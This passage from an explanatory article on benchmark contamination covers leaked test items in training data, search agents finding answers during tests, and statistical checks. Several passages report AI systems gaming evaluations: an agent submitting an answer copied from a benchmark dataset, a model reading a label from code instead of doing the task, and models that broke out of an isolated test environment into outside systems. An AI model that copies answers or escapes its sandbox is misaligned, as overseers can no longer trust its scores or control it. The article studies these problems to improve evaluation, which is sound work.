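That is about 105 of the 731 tasks. Some of these passes are easy to explain, because an incomplete fix can pass if the tests check too little. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks. Subtracting those leaves 5.0%, or about 36 tasks, that the model passed even though the main flaw should have made them harder. Using the agents' labels instead leaves fewer.

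| Reviewers | Broken | Broken and passed, at least | Tests check too little | Still unexplained, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 34.1% | 14.4% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 7.7% | 4.1% | 3.6% |

These minimums assume that the model solved every sound task. If it failed a tenth of them, the engineers' labels would put the share of tasks both broken and passed at 21.0%, up from 14.4%.

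Memorisation could explain the rest. A model that had trained on the original fix would have learned the function name that the tests require, just as GPT-5.2 seems to have learned about `edit_only`. Using its probe, OpenAI had already found some memorised material in Pro.

Luck is also a plausible explanation, particularly if it includes informed guesses. Programmers follow conventions, and a capable model can often work out from the surrounding code what a project's maintainers would call a new function. About 180 tasks are broken, excluding those with lax tests, and a model would need to guess right on only one in five of them to get 36 passes.

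The labels may also be wrong. The engineers marked 49 more tasks as broken than the agents did, which is more than the 36 tasks left to explain. An engineer may consider a requirement impossible to infer when a model could find it by reading nearby files. Tasks can also have several flaws, so some of the 36 may have lax tests as a secondary problem. Even with the agents' labels, about 26 tasks remain unexplained.

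A direct check would be to list the broken tasks and see which ones the model passed, and how. But OpenAI does not name the model that scored 80.3%, and Ganhotra points out that the company did not publish its labels for individual tasks.

The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% is weaker evidence of contamination than the passes on broken tasks. Models improved at programming over those months, and a better model would score higher on a clean benchmark too. General improvement is a less likely explanation for a pass on a task whose requirements nobody could guess. The rise is also 37 points instead of 57 if measured from the 43.6% that Deng and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 731 tasks. Differences in the harness, such as the number of steps a model may take, can also change a score without any change in the model.

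### Old texts that ask the same thing

The fixes behind SWE-bench have known sources, but a test item may also have a semantic duplicate, a text that asks the same thing in different words, even if the item's writer never used a source. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such texts in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They counted a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, so a more general problem with the same solution also counts.

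The search covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. The researchers converted every text and every benchmark item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. For each benchmark item, they took 100 candidates per dataset from the most similar 0.1% of texts. A language model then classified each candidate as a duplicate or not, and a stronger model rechecked those classified as duplicates.

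The search found at least one duplicate for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the items from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Duplicates of MBPP items are unsurprising because some of the exercises are very common tasks. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain several. The CodeForces figure is sensitive to mistakes by the judge, because a single match is enough to count an item as duplicated. If the judge wrongly accepted just 1.4% of unrelated pairs, about three-quarters of items would have a false match among 100 candidates. The second check makes errors on that scale less likely. The true share could also be higher than 76%, because the search left out 99% of the pretraining data.

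Developers' usual filters rarely catch such texts because most look for shared strings of words or characters. The most effective filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried, a search for matching strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that rephrased test items get past standard filters and raise a model's score on those items. Spiesberger and colleagues also examined what happens to items that have no duplicate in the training data.

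To find out, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. For each benchmark, they also chose a related one as a control to see whether the gains carried over. MuSR tests reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The semantic duplicates are simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic and the most heavily altered duplicates for MuSR.

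| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies: trained half / other half | After semantic duplicates: trained half / other half | Control, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | TrueDetective: 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3, 67.0 |

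The model's score rose by over 20 points on both halves of MuSR, including the half it had not trained on, but barely changed on the control. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark but not at related tasks. Texts that resembled MuSR items but were not duplicates made little difference.

The other benchmarks fit this description less well. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy to about 28%. Those results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's training data contained exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic test set, an error its developers have since fixed. On MBPP, the duplicates also raised the control score by 12 points, which looks like real progress in basic programming.

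Even the MuSR result has a weak control. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gives about 24%, so the control may have been too hard to show an improvement. Worked solutions from a better teacher model produced larger gains, so the model probably learned, in part, how to approach this type of story, which not everyone would count as contamination.

The researchers then repeated the MuSR experiment with a more realistic share of duplicates. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item. They fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and fine-tuned them again with 500 of those examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the other 125 items than those trained without them.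 Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The share of duplicates was also realistic only for each item on its own. Together, the duplicates made up 5% of the training examples, all for one benchmark, and the search had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's real data.

However, if an evaluator drops the benchmark items found to have duplicates, the score on the rest may still be unreliable. In the experiments on MuSR, the score on the remaining items rose as much as the score on the items with duplicates.

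### A model trained on reworded GPQA questions

Reworded test questions can easily enter training data by accident, as a case from July 2026 shows. A German consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the first version of the model's technical report put it 9.6 points ahead of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores within two weeks.

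In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain how GPQA's test questions got into their training data. One of their datasets, QA-base, was supposed to contain paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Many benchmarks have a separate training set for this purpose. GPQA has none, but the website that hosts it labels its only set of questions "train" by default. The software that built QA-base selected data by label, so it paraphrased the test questions and included them in English and in machine-translated German. People who examined the published dataset noticed the questions and told the team.

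The team had tracked the model's benchmark scores during training and seen nothing unusual. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data came in. Over the same period, its scores rose by 18.3 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and by 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics questions. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data in that phase. The 11-point rise on GPQA-Diamond can't all be attributed to the leak, because the model was also improving at other subjects and the report doesn't include a comparison run without the leaked questions.

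A further audit found the same error for three other benchmarks, none of which the team had used to evaluate the model. Droste and colleagues recalculated every model's average without GPQA, and the rankings in the report did not change. They now check each dataset against a list based on its original publication instead of trusting the label. They also screen their training data for word sequences that match the benchmarks. The list addresses the cause of this incident. Judging by the filters Spiesberger and colleagues tested, the screening would probably miss many paraphrases, and an English word filter would not detect a German translation.

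GPQA was an old benchmark by 2026, so its release date offered no protection against contamination. But its questions could easily be republished under a new date. If someone translated GPQA into another language and released it as a new benchmark, it would be newer than Soofi S, even though the model had already trained on its questions in two languages.

The consortium cites the episode as an example of why open data is valuable, since outsiders could find the error only by reading the dataset. This is a fair argument, and it also applies to Olmo 3. Outsiders cannot search the data of most leading models, so the lack of similar reports about them is not evidence that their data is cleaner.

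### Sorting the items of B

M's evaluator now has 400 items with older sources and 100 with sources from January 2026 or later. M answered 310 of the 500 correctly, but based on that total alone, it could have answered none or all of the 100 items with newer sources correctly. The evaluator therefore needs the results for each item and should report the two groups separately.

Some of the 400 items are more suspect than others. If an item asks for the diagnosis in a 2024 case report that states it, M may be reproducing the answer from its training data. An item that requires only facts from an old textbook is less of a concern, because knowing those facts is part of the ability that B is supposed to measure. The evaluator should record whether each source contains the answer, the method of solution or only background knowledge, and treat the items whose sources contain the answer as the least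 reliable.

The other 100 items are safer for M but could still be contaminated, because their sources appeared between January and B's publication in April, and M's post-training continued until June. M could also have trained on older texts that B's makers never saw and that contain essentially the same questions. The evaluator can search the web for such texts, as the MathArena researchers did, but only M's developer can search the training data.

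## Checking whether the model found answers during the test

The checks on dates and sources cover only what model M learned before the test. M could also have found benchmark B's answers during the test, because its evaluator ran it with a web search tool in August 2026, when the answers had been online for four months. This is possible whatever M's training dates, and it applies to the 100 items with the newest sources as much as to the rest.

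An evaluator has to check every run for answers the model found, because a model may come across an answer in one run and miss it in the next. A different search tool may also return different pages, and new copies of a benchmark can appear on the web at any time.

Suppose the logs show that M opened a page with B's answers on 20 items and got all 20 right. The evaluator blocks the page and runs those items again, and M gets 10 right. The lookups therefore added

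(20 / 500) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points, and M's score without them is 60%. Marking all 20 answers wrong would have cut the score to 58%, which is too low because M could answer half of those items unaided. The evaluator needs to know both how many answers M looked up and how many it would have got right anyway. The second number is harder to find.

### Benchmark copies on Hugging Face

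Search-time contamination occurs when a model finds a test item or its answer on the web during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure it, in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three search agents made by Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions; and GPQA. They then searched the agents' logs for copies of the benchmarks hosted on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models.

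The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1% of the SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of the GPQA questions. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset and submitted that instead.

Han and colleagues then reran the affected questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the copies added only about half a point to the overall HLE score. However, the two best models without tools were 0.1 points apart on HLE at the time.

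The problem may be more widespread, because the check covered only Hugging Face addresses that included a benchmark's name and missed any answers on blogs, in papers or on forums. The extent of the problem also depends on the agent's search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's previews.

### Three grades of leak

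Finding a page about a benchmark is not the same as finding an answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, separate three grades of leak and detect each in a different way:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include a link that suggests a benchmark or a question bank. A list of address patterns picks these out.
- **Question context:** the agent opens a page with the wording of the question but not the answer. The test is the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, relative to the question's length.
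- **Explicit answer:** the agent opens a page with both the question and its answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges whether this has happened.

On one benchmark, the judge caught 83% of the explicit leaks that people had identified. When it reported a leak, it was right about 95% of the time or more on the two benchmarks where people checked.

Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. HLE-149 is a set of checked biology and chemistry questions from HLE. The last two columns compare questions with and without a suspicious link in the search results.

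| Benchmark | Questions | Answer retrieved | Accuracy when retrieved | Accuracy without a suspicious link | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
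| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9% | 74.4% | 80.0% |

When the agent retrieved an answer, it was more than 95% accurate on three of the six benchmarks. MedXpertQA was the clearest exception, but even there the agent was far more accurate when it retrieved an answer than when it didn't.

The headline result is that search-time contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This appears to be the difference on HLE-149 between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions without a suspicious link, 20.8%. A suspicious link could be any page on GitHub, or an address containing the word "quiz", and the agent may never have opened it. The agent retrieved an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which would have added at most about 2 points to its score.

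The comparison also assumes, as Wang and colleagues state, that the two groups of questions are equally hard. Their results make this doubtful. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions with a suspicious link, and it's hard to see how a link to an answer would hurt. More likely, the agent searched for longer on hard questions and so found more links. On HLE-149, the agent did better on questions with a suspicious link, but the groups had 77 and 72 questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

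Han and colleagues saw the same problem with GPQA, where comparing different questions hid the effect of retrieving a copy. Their agents were no more accurate on questions for which they retrieved a copy than on the others, but one agent's accuracy fell when the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again.

Inflation may be largest on MedMCQA, where the agent retrieved almost a quarter of the answers. Without web search, it scored 72.5% on the whole benchmark. If it would also have scored 72.5% on the 507 questions whose answers it retrieved, retrieval added 5.4 points. If it would instead have scored 84.7%, as it did on the remaining questions, retrieval added 2.5 points. Both estimates depend on a guess about how hard the 507 questions are, and only rerunning those questions with the answers blocked would measure the effect directly.

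Frequent leaks don't always raise the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page with the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. Its accuracy was 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could evidently answer most of the questions without those pages.

### Running the flagged questions again

Anthropic used the better method on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require a lot of web searching. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a system of several cooperating agents first scored 86.81%. In March 2026, an improved detection process flagged 11 of its answers as unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The system still got 8 right, and its corrected score was 86.57%.

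Marking all 11 flagged answers wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. For its best single agent, Anthropic did mark the three flagged answers wrong, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Marking answers wrong takes less work and prevents an inflated score, but it overstates the effect of the leak.

These corrections are tiny, but they include only the leaks that Anthropic detected. On HLE, the company blocked known sites, used another Claude model to review every transcript (the full record of a run), and had people check the cases it flagged. The improved process still found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

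### Searching or confirming

A search agent may also know an answer before the test and use the web only to confirm it. Its score on a search benchmark then partly reflects memory, which is a separate problem from search-time contamination. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on BrowseComp with all tools removed, and they answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. This measure can overstate what the models remember, because one lucky guess in four attempts is enough.

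The researchers then gave the models a search tool for a fixed library of documents, from which they had removed everything that supported the right answers. Average accuracy was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without any tools. They conclude that agents mostly guess from memory and search for confirmation. Their analysis of search queries supports this, because in more than half of the queries the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document.

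The fall in accuracy has other possible explanations. The library still contained documents chosen to look relevant, and these may have misled the models. A model may also have dropped a correct guess because it found no support for it. That would lower its score, but many users would prefer this behavior to an unsupported answer.

To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. Without tools, all 11 models scored below 2%. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop ranged from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, so the older benchmark had inflated some models' scores much more than others.

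The drop probably didn't happen because the new questions are harder, since people who tried both benchmarks solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. Recent questions therefore help separate searching from remembering. But *LiveBrowseComp* is now on Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues' agents found answers, so its questions need the same protection against search-time contamination as any others.

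### Answers left in the test files

Even without internet access, a model can find an answer if the evaluator has left it in the test files. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found several cases in CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. In one task, the model had to run three programs and report the label of the orange line in the final plot. GPT-5.4 read the label in the plotting program's code without running any of the three programs.

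Some coding benchmarks in the SWE-bench family have had a similar problem. Their files contained later versions of the project, including the fix that the model was supposed to write.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a study of harnesses for coding agents, found this gap in SWE-bench Multilingual. The researchers compared eight models' scores on 300 tasks before and after removing the later history. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Each score came from a single run, so a 2-point drop (six tasks) could be chance. But none of the eight models scored higher after the change, which would be unlikely if the fixes in that history had made no difference.

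The public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had the same gap. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues estimate in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) that it raised affected models' scores by up to 6.9 points. This suggests another explanation for how a model passed broken Pro tasks in OpenAI's audit. If the leftover fixes were available in that run, the model could have read the names that the tests required, without having memorised or guessed them.

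Deleting the leftover files closes this gap, and cutting off the internet prevents web lookups, but only if the isolation holds. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into outside systems. Hugging Face also disclosed the incident. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the models were trying to get the answers or the scoring software. They recommend monitoring the environment's boundary separately, because a transcript from inside a breached environment is not reliable evidence.

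### What the checks catch and cost

Blocking websites is the easiest check, but it works only for sites the evaluator knows about. HLE and GPQA both restrict access to their official copies on Hugging Face, but other users have uploaded unrestricted copies. Limiting an agent to reputable sources doesn't solve the problem either. An agent called Valyu, which searches curated collections, found no answers to the 100 MedQA questions that Wang and colleagues gave it. But it found answers to at least 65 of 100 PubMedQA questions, because those questions come from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers that Valyu searches.

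Search engines' date filters don't reliably exclude later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested them on forecasting questions, for which an agent should see only pages from before the event. With the filters on, the retrieved pages directly revealed the answer to 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.10 when it used pages with leaked information and 0.24 when it used pages without it (lower is better).

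An offline snapshot is a fixed collection of documents that the agent searches instead of the live web. The evaluator can inspect it for answers before the test, and every model gets the same pages. However, someone has to collect enough documents to make each question answerable. The score also reflects searching a small collection, which may be easier than searching the web.

None of these measures shows what the model did, so the evaluator also needs to review transcripts. People can't read all of them, because a single task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Mohl and colleagues tested whether other models could review transcripts, using human judgements as the standard. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the transcripts in which a model had access to an answer and wrongly flagged 16% of the clean ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged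 5%.

At those rates, GPT-5.4 would catch 14 of M's 20 lookups and wrongly flag about 77 of the other 480 transcripts. A person would have to check about 90 transcripts and would still miss six lookups. The actual numbers could be quite different, because accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks. On a cybersecurity benchmark, where searching for hidden information is part of the task, the models flagged almost everything.

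Checking a sample is cheaper. If a share *r* of the transcripts contain a violation and the reviewer catches a share *s* of those, the chance of finding none in *n* transcripts is

(1 − rs)ⁿ

Mohl and colleagues assume that people catch 80% of violations and automated reviewers catch 50%. At those rates, ruling out a violation rate of 5% or more with about 95% confidence would require a person to check 75 transcripts, or an automated reviewer to check 120, and find no violations.

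This wouldn't be enough for M. Its 20 lookups are 4% of the items, and a person reading 75 transcripts would have about a 9% chance of missing them all. An evaluator can spot a serious problem from a sample, but would have to review every transcript to correct a score by 2 points.

The review itself need not be expensive. Wang and colleagues spent $858 on their experiments, including $221 on the judge model, or about three cents for each of the 6,803 questions. Commercial agents cost far more per question to run. Gemini Deep Research alone cost $200 for 200 questions. These agents also return only a summary and a list of links, so an outsider can't see every search or what the agent did with the results.

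### When looking something up is part of the task

Looking things up is a real skill. Doctors consult references, programmers read documentation, and a model that finds a reliable answer quickly is useful. So whether a lookup during a test is legitimate depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

CORE-Bench is supposed to measure whether a model can reproduce research, but in this task the model reproduced nothing. It read the label in the plotting code, which is sensible only for someone who just wants the label. A programmer may search a project's history for clues, but the history won't contain the fix for a new bug, so a score that depends on finding the fix there will overstate how well the model handles new bugs.

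Han and colleagues argue that benchmarks like HLE were never designed to measure search, since their scoring ignores how well an agent finds and uses information. They recommend testing search agents on benchmarks built for that purpose, such as BrowseComp. Even on those benchmarks, an agent that copies from an answer file shows only that it can find that file.

The evaluator should switch off web search for the whole run if B is meant to measure what M knows and can work out. If B is meant to measure web research, M may open the 2024 case report behind an item and draw a diagnosis from it. Copying from B's answer page isn't legitimate in either case, because the questions M's users ask won't come with an answer page.

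## Testing a score for signs of contamination

Model M answered 310 of benchmark B's 500 items correctly, before any correction for answers it looked up. When the evaluator sorted the items by the age of their sources, M had answered 256 of the 400 older items correctly (64%) and 54 of the 100 newer ones (54%). Contamination could explain this gap, because M had more opportunity to train on the older sources. The gap could also be due to chance, or to the newer items being harder.

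Evaluators can try to separate these explanations without seeing the training data. They have three main kinds of test:

| Test | What the evaluator compares | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Accuracy on items from before and after the model's cutoff | Many dated items on both sides of a known cutoff |
| Twin benchmark | Accuracy on the original items and on rewritten or freshly written ones | New items that are equally hard |
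| Memory probe | How well the model can reproduce or recognise the items, and how well it does this for a control set | A control set the model cannot have seen and, for some probes, the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text |

### Estimating the gap

In a before-and-after comparison, the evaluator subtracts the model's accuracy on items dated after its cutoff from its accuracy on items dated before it. The standard error indicates how much this gap would vary if the benchmark's makers had happened to choose other items of the same kinds:

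gap = p_old − p_new

standard error = √( p_old(1 − p_old)/n_old + p_new(1 − p_new)/n_new )

Here *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of items in each group. For M, the gap is 10 points and the standard error is

√( 0.64 × 0.36/400 + 0.54 × 0.46/100 ) = 0.055

or 5.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −1 to 21 points. The true gap could be zero or twice the observed one, so the test settles nothing.

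About four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from the 100 newer items. If the true gap is 10 points, a test with these group sizes has about a 44% chance of detecting it. Raising that to 80%, a common target, would take about 356 newer items alongside the 400 older ones. Having the same chance of detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,480 items in each group, and with only 400 older items, no number of newer ones would be enough.

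Few test items are newer than the latest models' training cutoffs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) is a review of research on AI-written code. It notes that the stated cutoffs of leading models now reach mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of later tasks. It found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, so an evaluator would have to estimate one before splitting the items.

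A bigger sample would still not reveal a leak that affects both groups equally. If copies of all 500 items had entered M's post-training data, M's accuracy would have risen on both older and newer items, with little or no change in the gap.

### Correcting for changes in difficulty

To check whether the newer items are harder, the evaluator can give both groups of items to humans or to other models:

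adjusted gap = (p_old − p_new for M) − (p_old − p_new for the reference group)

Suppose human experts score 70% on B's older items and 66% on the newer ones. Difficulty could then account for 4 points of M's 10-point gap, leaving 6 unexplained. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* used human forecasters in this way.

The correction assumes that a change in difficulty affects M and the reference group equally. This is doubtful if the reference group is human, because humans find some things hard that models find easy. Other models may be a better match, but they must not have trained on one set of items more than the other. The reference group's results also add sampling error, although this matters less if the reference group and M tend to miss the same items.

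*Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a finer correction. It scores each item's difficulty by the share of reference models that answer it correctly. These models must either predate the benchmark or have training data verified as clean. The evaluator then resamples the two groups of items so that they have the same mix of difficulties. The paper also warns against measuring accuracy on the same items used to fit a contamination detector, because this can produce a gap even without contamination. Sorting items by date avoids this problem because the dates don't depend on the model's answers.

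*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) estimates difficulty without a reference group, using a statistical model to predict how hard a task will be before any AI agent attempts it. Agents should find a task easier than predicted if they already know the solution. A Django task that OpenAI had cited as an example of contamination was 0.56 standard deviations easier for agents than predicted. A difference of that size on one task could easily be a prediction error, so the method is better for choosing tasks to inspect than for proving contamination.

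### Early and recent comparisons

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) treated training cutoffs as a natural experiment. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a cutoff of September 2021, on 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, all taken from the programming contest site Codeforces. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. A model that has memorised solutions should do better on problems with many copies online, but only if those problems predate its cutoff.

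GPT-4's results fit this pattern. Before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the GitHub count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case, after controlling for the problem's difficulty. After the cutoff, the increase was 0.0%, with a 95% interval from −1.4% to 1.4%. This is better evidence of contamination than a drop in accuracy, because harder problems alone would not explain why the association disappeared. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the intervals for the two periods overlap. When presenting the work in 2024, Roberts and colleagues said they also wanted a statistically significant difference between the periods before drawing a firm conclusion.

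Roberts and colleagues ran the same test on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The models had to give the final number directly. They solved some of the 765 older puzzles and none of the 72 newer ones. Roberts and colleagues were fairly sure that the models had memorised answers, because the models got any right at all.

The Codeforces problems also changed over time. The typical example input in the problem descriptions grew from 18 characters to 38 after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other changes that affected the results.

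*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found a larger drop for GPT-4o. On tasks from after its cutoff, it passed 32.8% in Java, compared with 52.0% on earlier tasks, and 21.6% in Scala, compared with 35.8%. Its pass rate stayed about the same in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data. Harder tasks might be expected to lower the pass rate in all four programming languages, but GPT-4o's accuracy in OCaml and Haskell was low throughout, so it had less room to fall.

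*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has 322 contest problems in which a program must send queries to obtain hidden information. For each year, the researchers averaged a model's accuracy on all problems from that year or later. These averages changed gradually, with no sharp break, for all six models they checked.

This method could hide a sudden drop, because each average includes all the later years. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems from before 2024 and 40% of those from 2024 and 2025, with equal numbers every year. The averages starting in 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024 would be 52%, 50%, 47% and 40%, so the 20-point drop would look gradual. Plotting each year separately would show the drop, but each point would be based on fewer problems.

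To avoid older material, *CurveShift* (2026) filtered results from LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, so that each model was scored only on problems released after that model. This kept only about 15% of the results. The problems also came from a different period for each model, so the comparison between models partly reflected changes in the problems. The paper therefore treats the filtered result as a robustness check and does not claim that it corrects for contamination.

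### When rewriting a question removes the drop

Whether a drop appears also depends on how questions are written from their sources. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to write questions based on the papers' theorems, each with a single answer and more than five steps of reasoning. After automatic filtering and human checks, 1,643 questions remained. They tested eight models from four families, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

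Scores did not generally drop after the cutoffs. In physics, all eight models did better on questions from later papers, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. In mathematics, six did better and two did worse. Across both subjects, scores rose by an average of 2.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78.

That interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 16 results (eight models in two subjects) as independent. The models answered the same questions, so a few months with easy questions would have raised several scores at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier.

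They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same kind of papers, with five missing terms in each. This time accuracy mostly fell:

| Papers | Model | Change after the cutoff, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 400 papers from the new collection | o4-mini | −0.7 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.3 |
| | Llama 4 Scout | −1.5 |
| Papers from RealMath, an earlier benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | −3.8 |
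| | Llama 3.1 405B | −5.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5 |

The drops on the new collection are small. Its 400 abstracts have 2,000 blanks, and if about half come from each side of the cutoff, the standard error is roughly 2 points. The RealMath results are more convincing.

The researchers also had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the method needed to solve them. For example, a problem about matching parentheses became one about matching square brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on the later original problems, but showed no clear drop on the rewritten ones. Rewriting had a less consistent effect on multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia. GPT-4's score change on later questions went from −1.0 points with the originals to +2.8 with the rewritten versions, but GPT-4o-mini's score still fell by 5.0 points, compared with 7.6 on the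 originals.

A drop on questions about recent events isn't necessarily a sign of contamination. A model can't know about events after its training, so its accuracy should fall even if it never saw a test question.

To look for a mechanism, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo2-7B-Instruct, an open model, and wrote a fill-in-the-blank question and a reasoning question for each. They then ranked documents from a sample of 10,000 using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributes to a given answer. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases and in the top three in every case. For the reasoning questions, it ranked first in 17.5% of cases and in the top three in 25%.

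The contrast is partly a result of the experiment's design, because a fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract. Forty papers is also a small sample, and OLMo2 was not one of the models in the comparison by date. But the experiment shows that the usual signs of contamination can be weak even when a model has trained on a question's source.

As Zhang and colleagues say, a model may therefore be contaminated even if its accuracy does not drop on newer questions. Easier newer questions may hide the benefit of having seen the older sources. If contamination raised a model's accuracy on older questions by 5 points and the newer questions were 5 points easier, the gap would be zero. The model may also have seen the sources but gained nothing from them on these questions, in which case its score is not inflated.

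### Rewritten and freshly written twins

Evaluators without items from different periods can build a twin benchmark by writing new versions of existing items, then check whether the model does worse on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

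If each new item matches an old one, the evaluator can also compare results pair by pair, which makes the test more precise. Suppose the evaluator writes a matching new item for each of B's 400 older items, and M gets 64% of the old items and 58% of the new ones right. M gets only the old item right in 52 pairs and only the new item right in 28. The gap is 6 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 10. If the evaluator treated the two sets as unrelated, the interval would run from about −1 to 13 and include zero.

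The twins must be as hard as the originals, but even a careful paraphrase can change the difficulty. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites a study of the benchmark HellaSwag in which clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases than on the originals. Without a control, an evaluator could mistake that difference for contamination.

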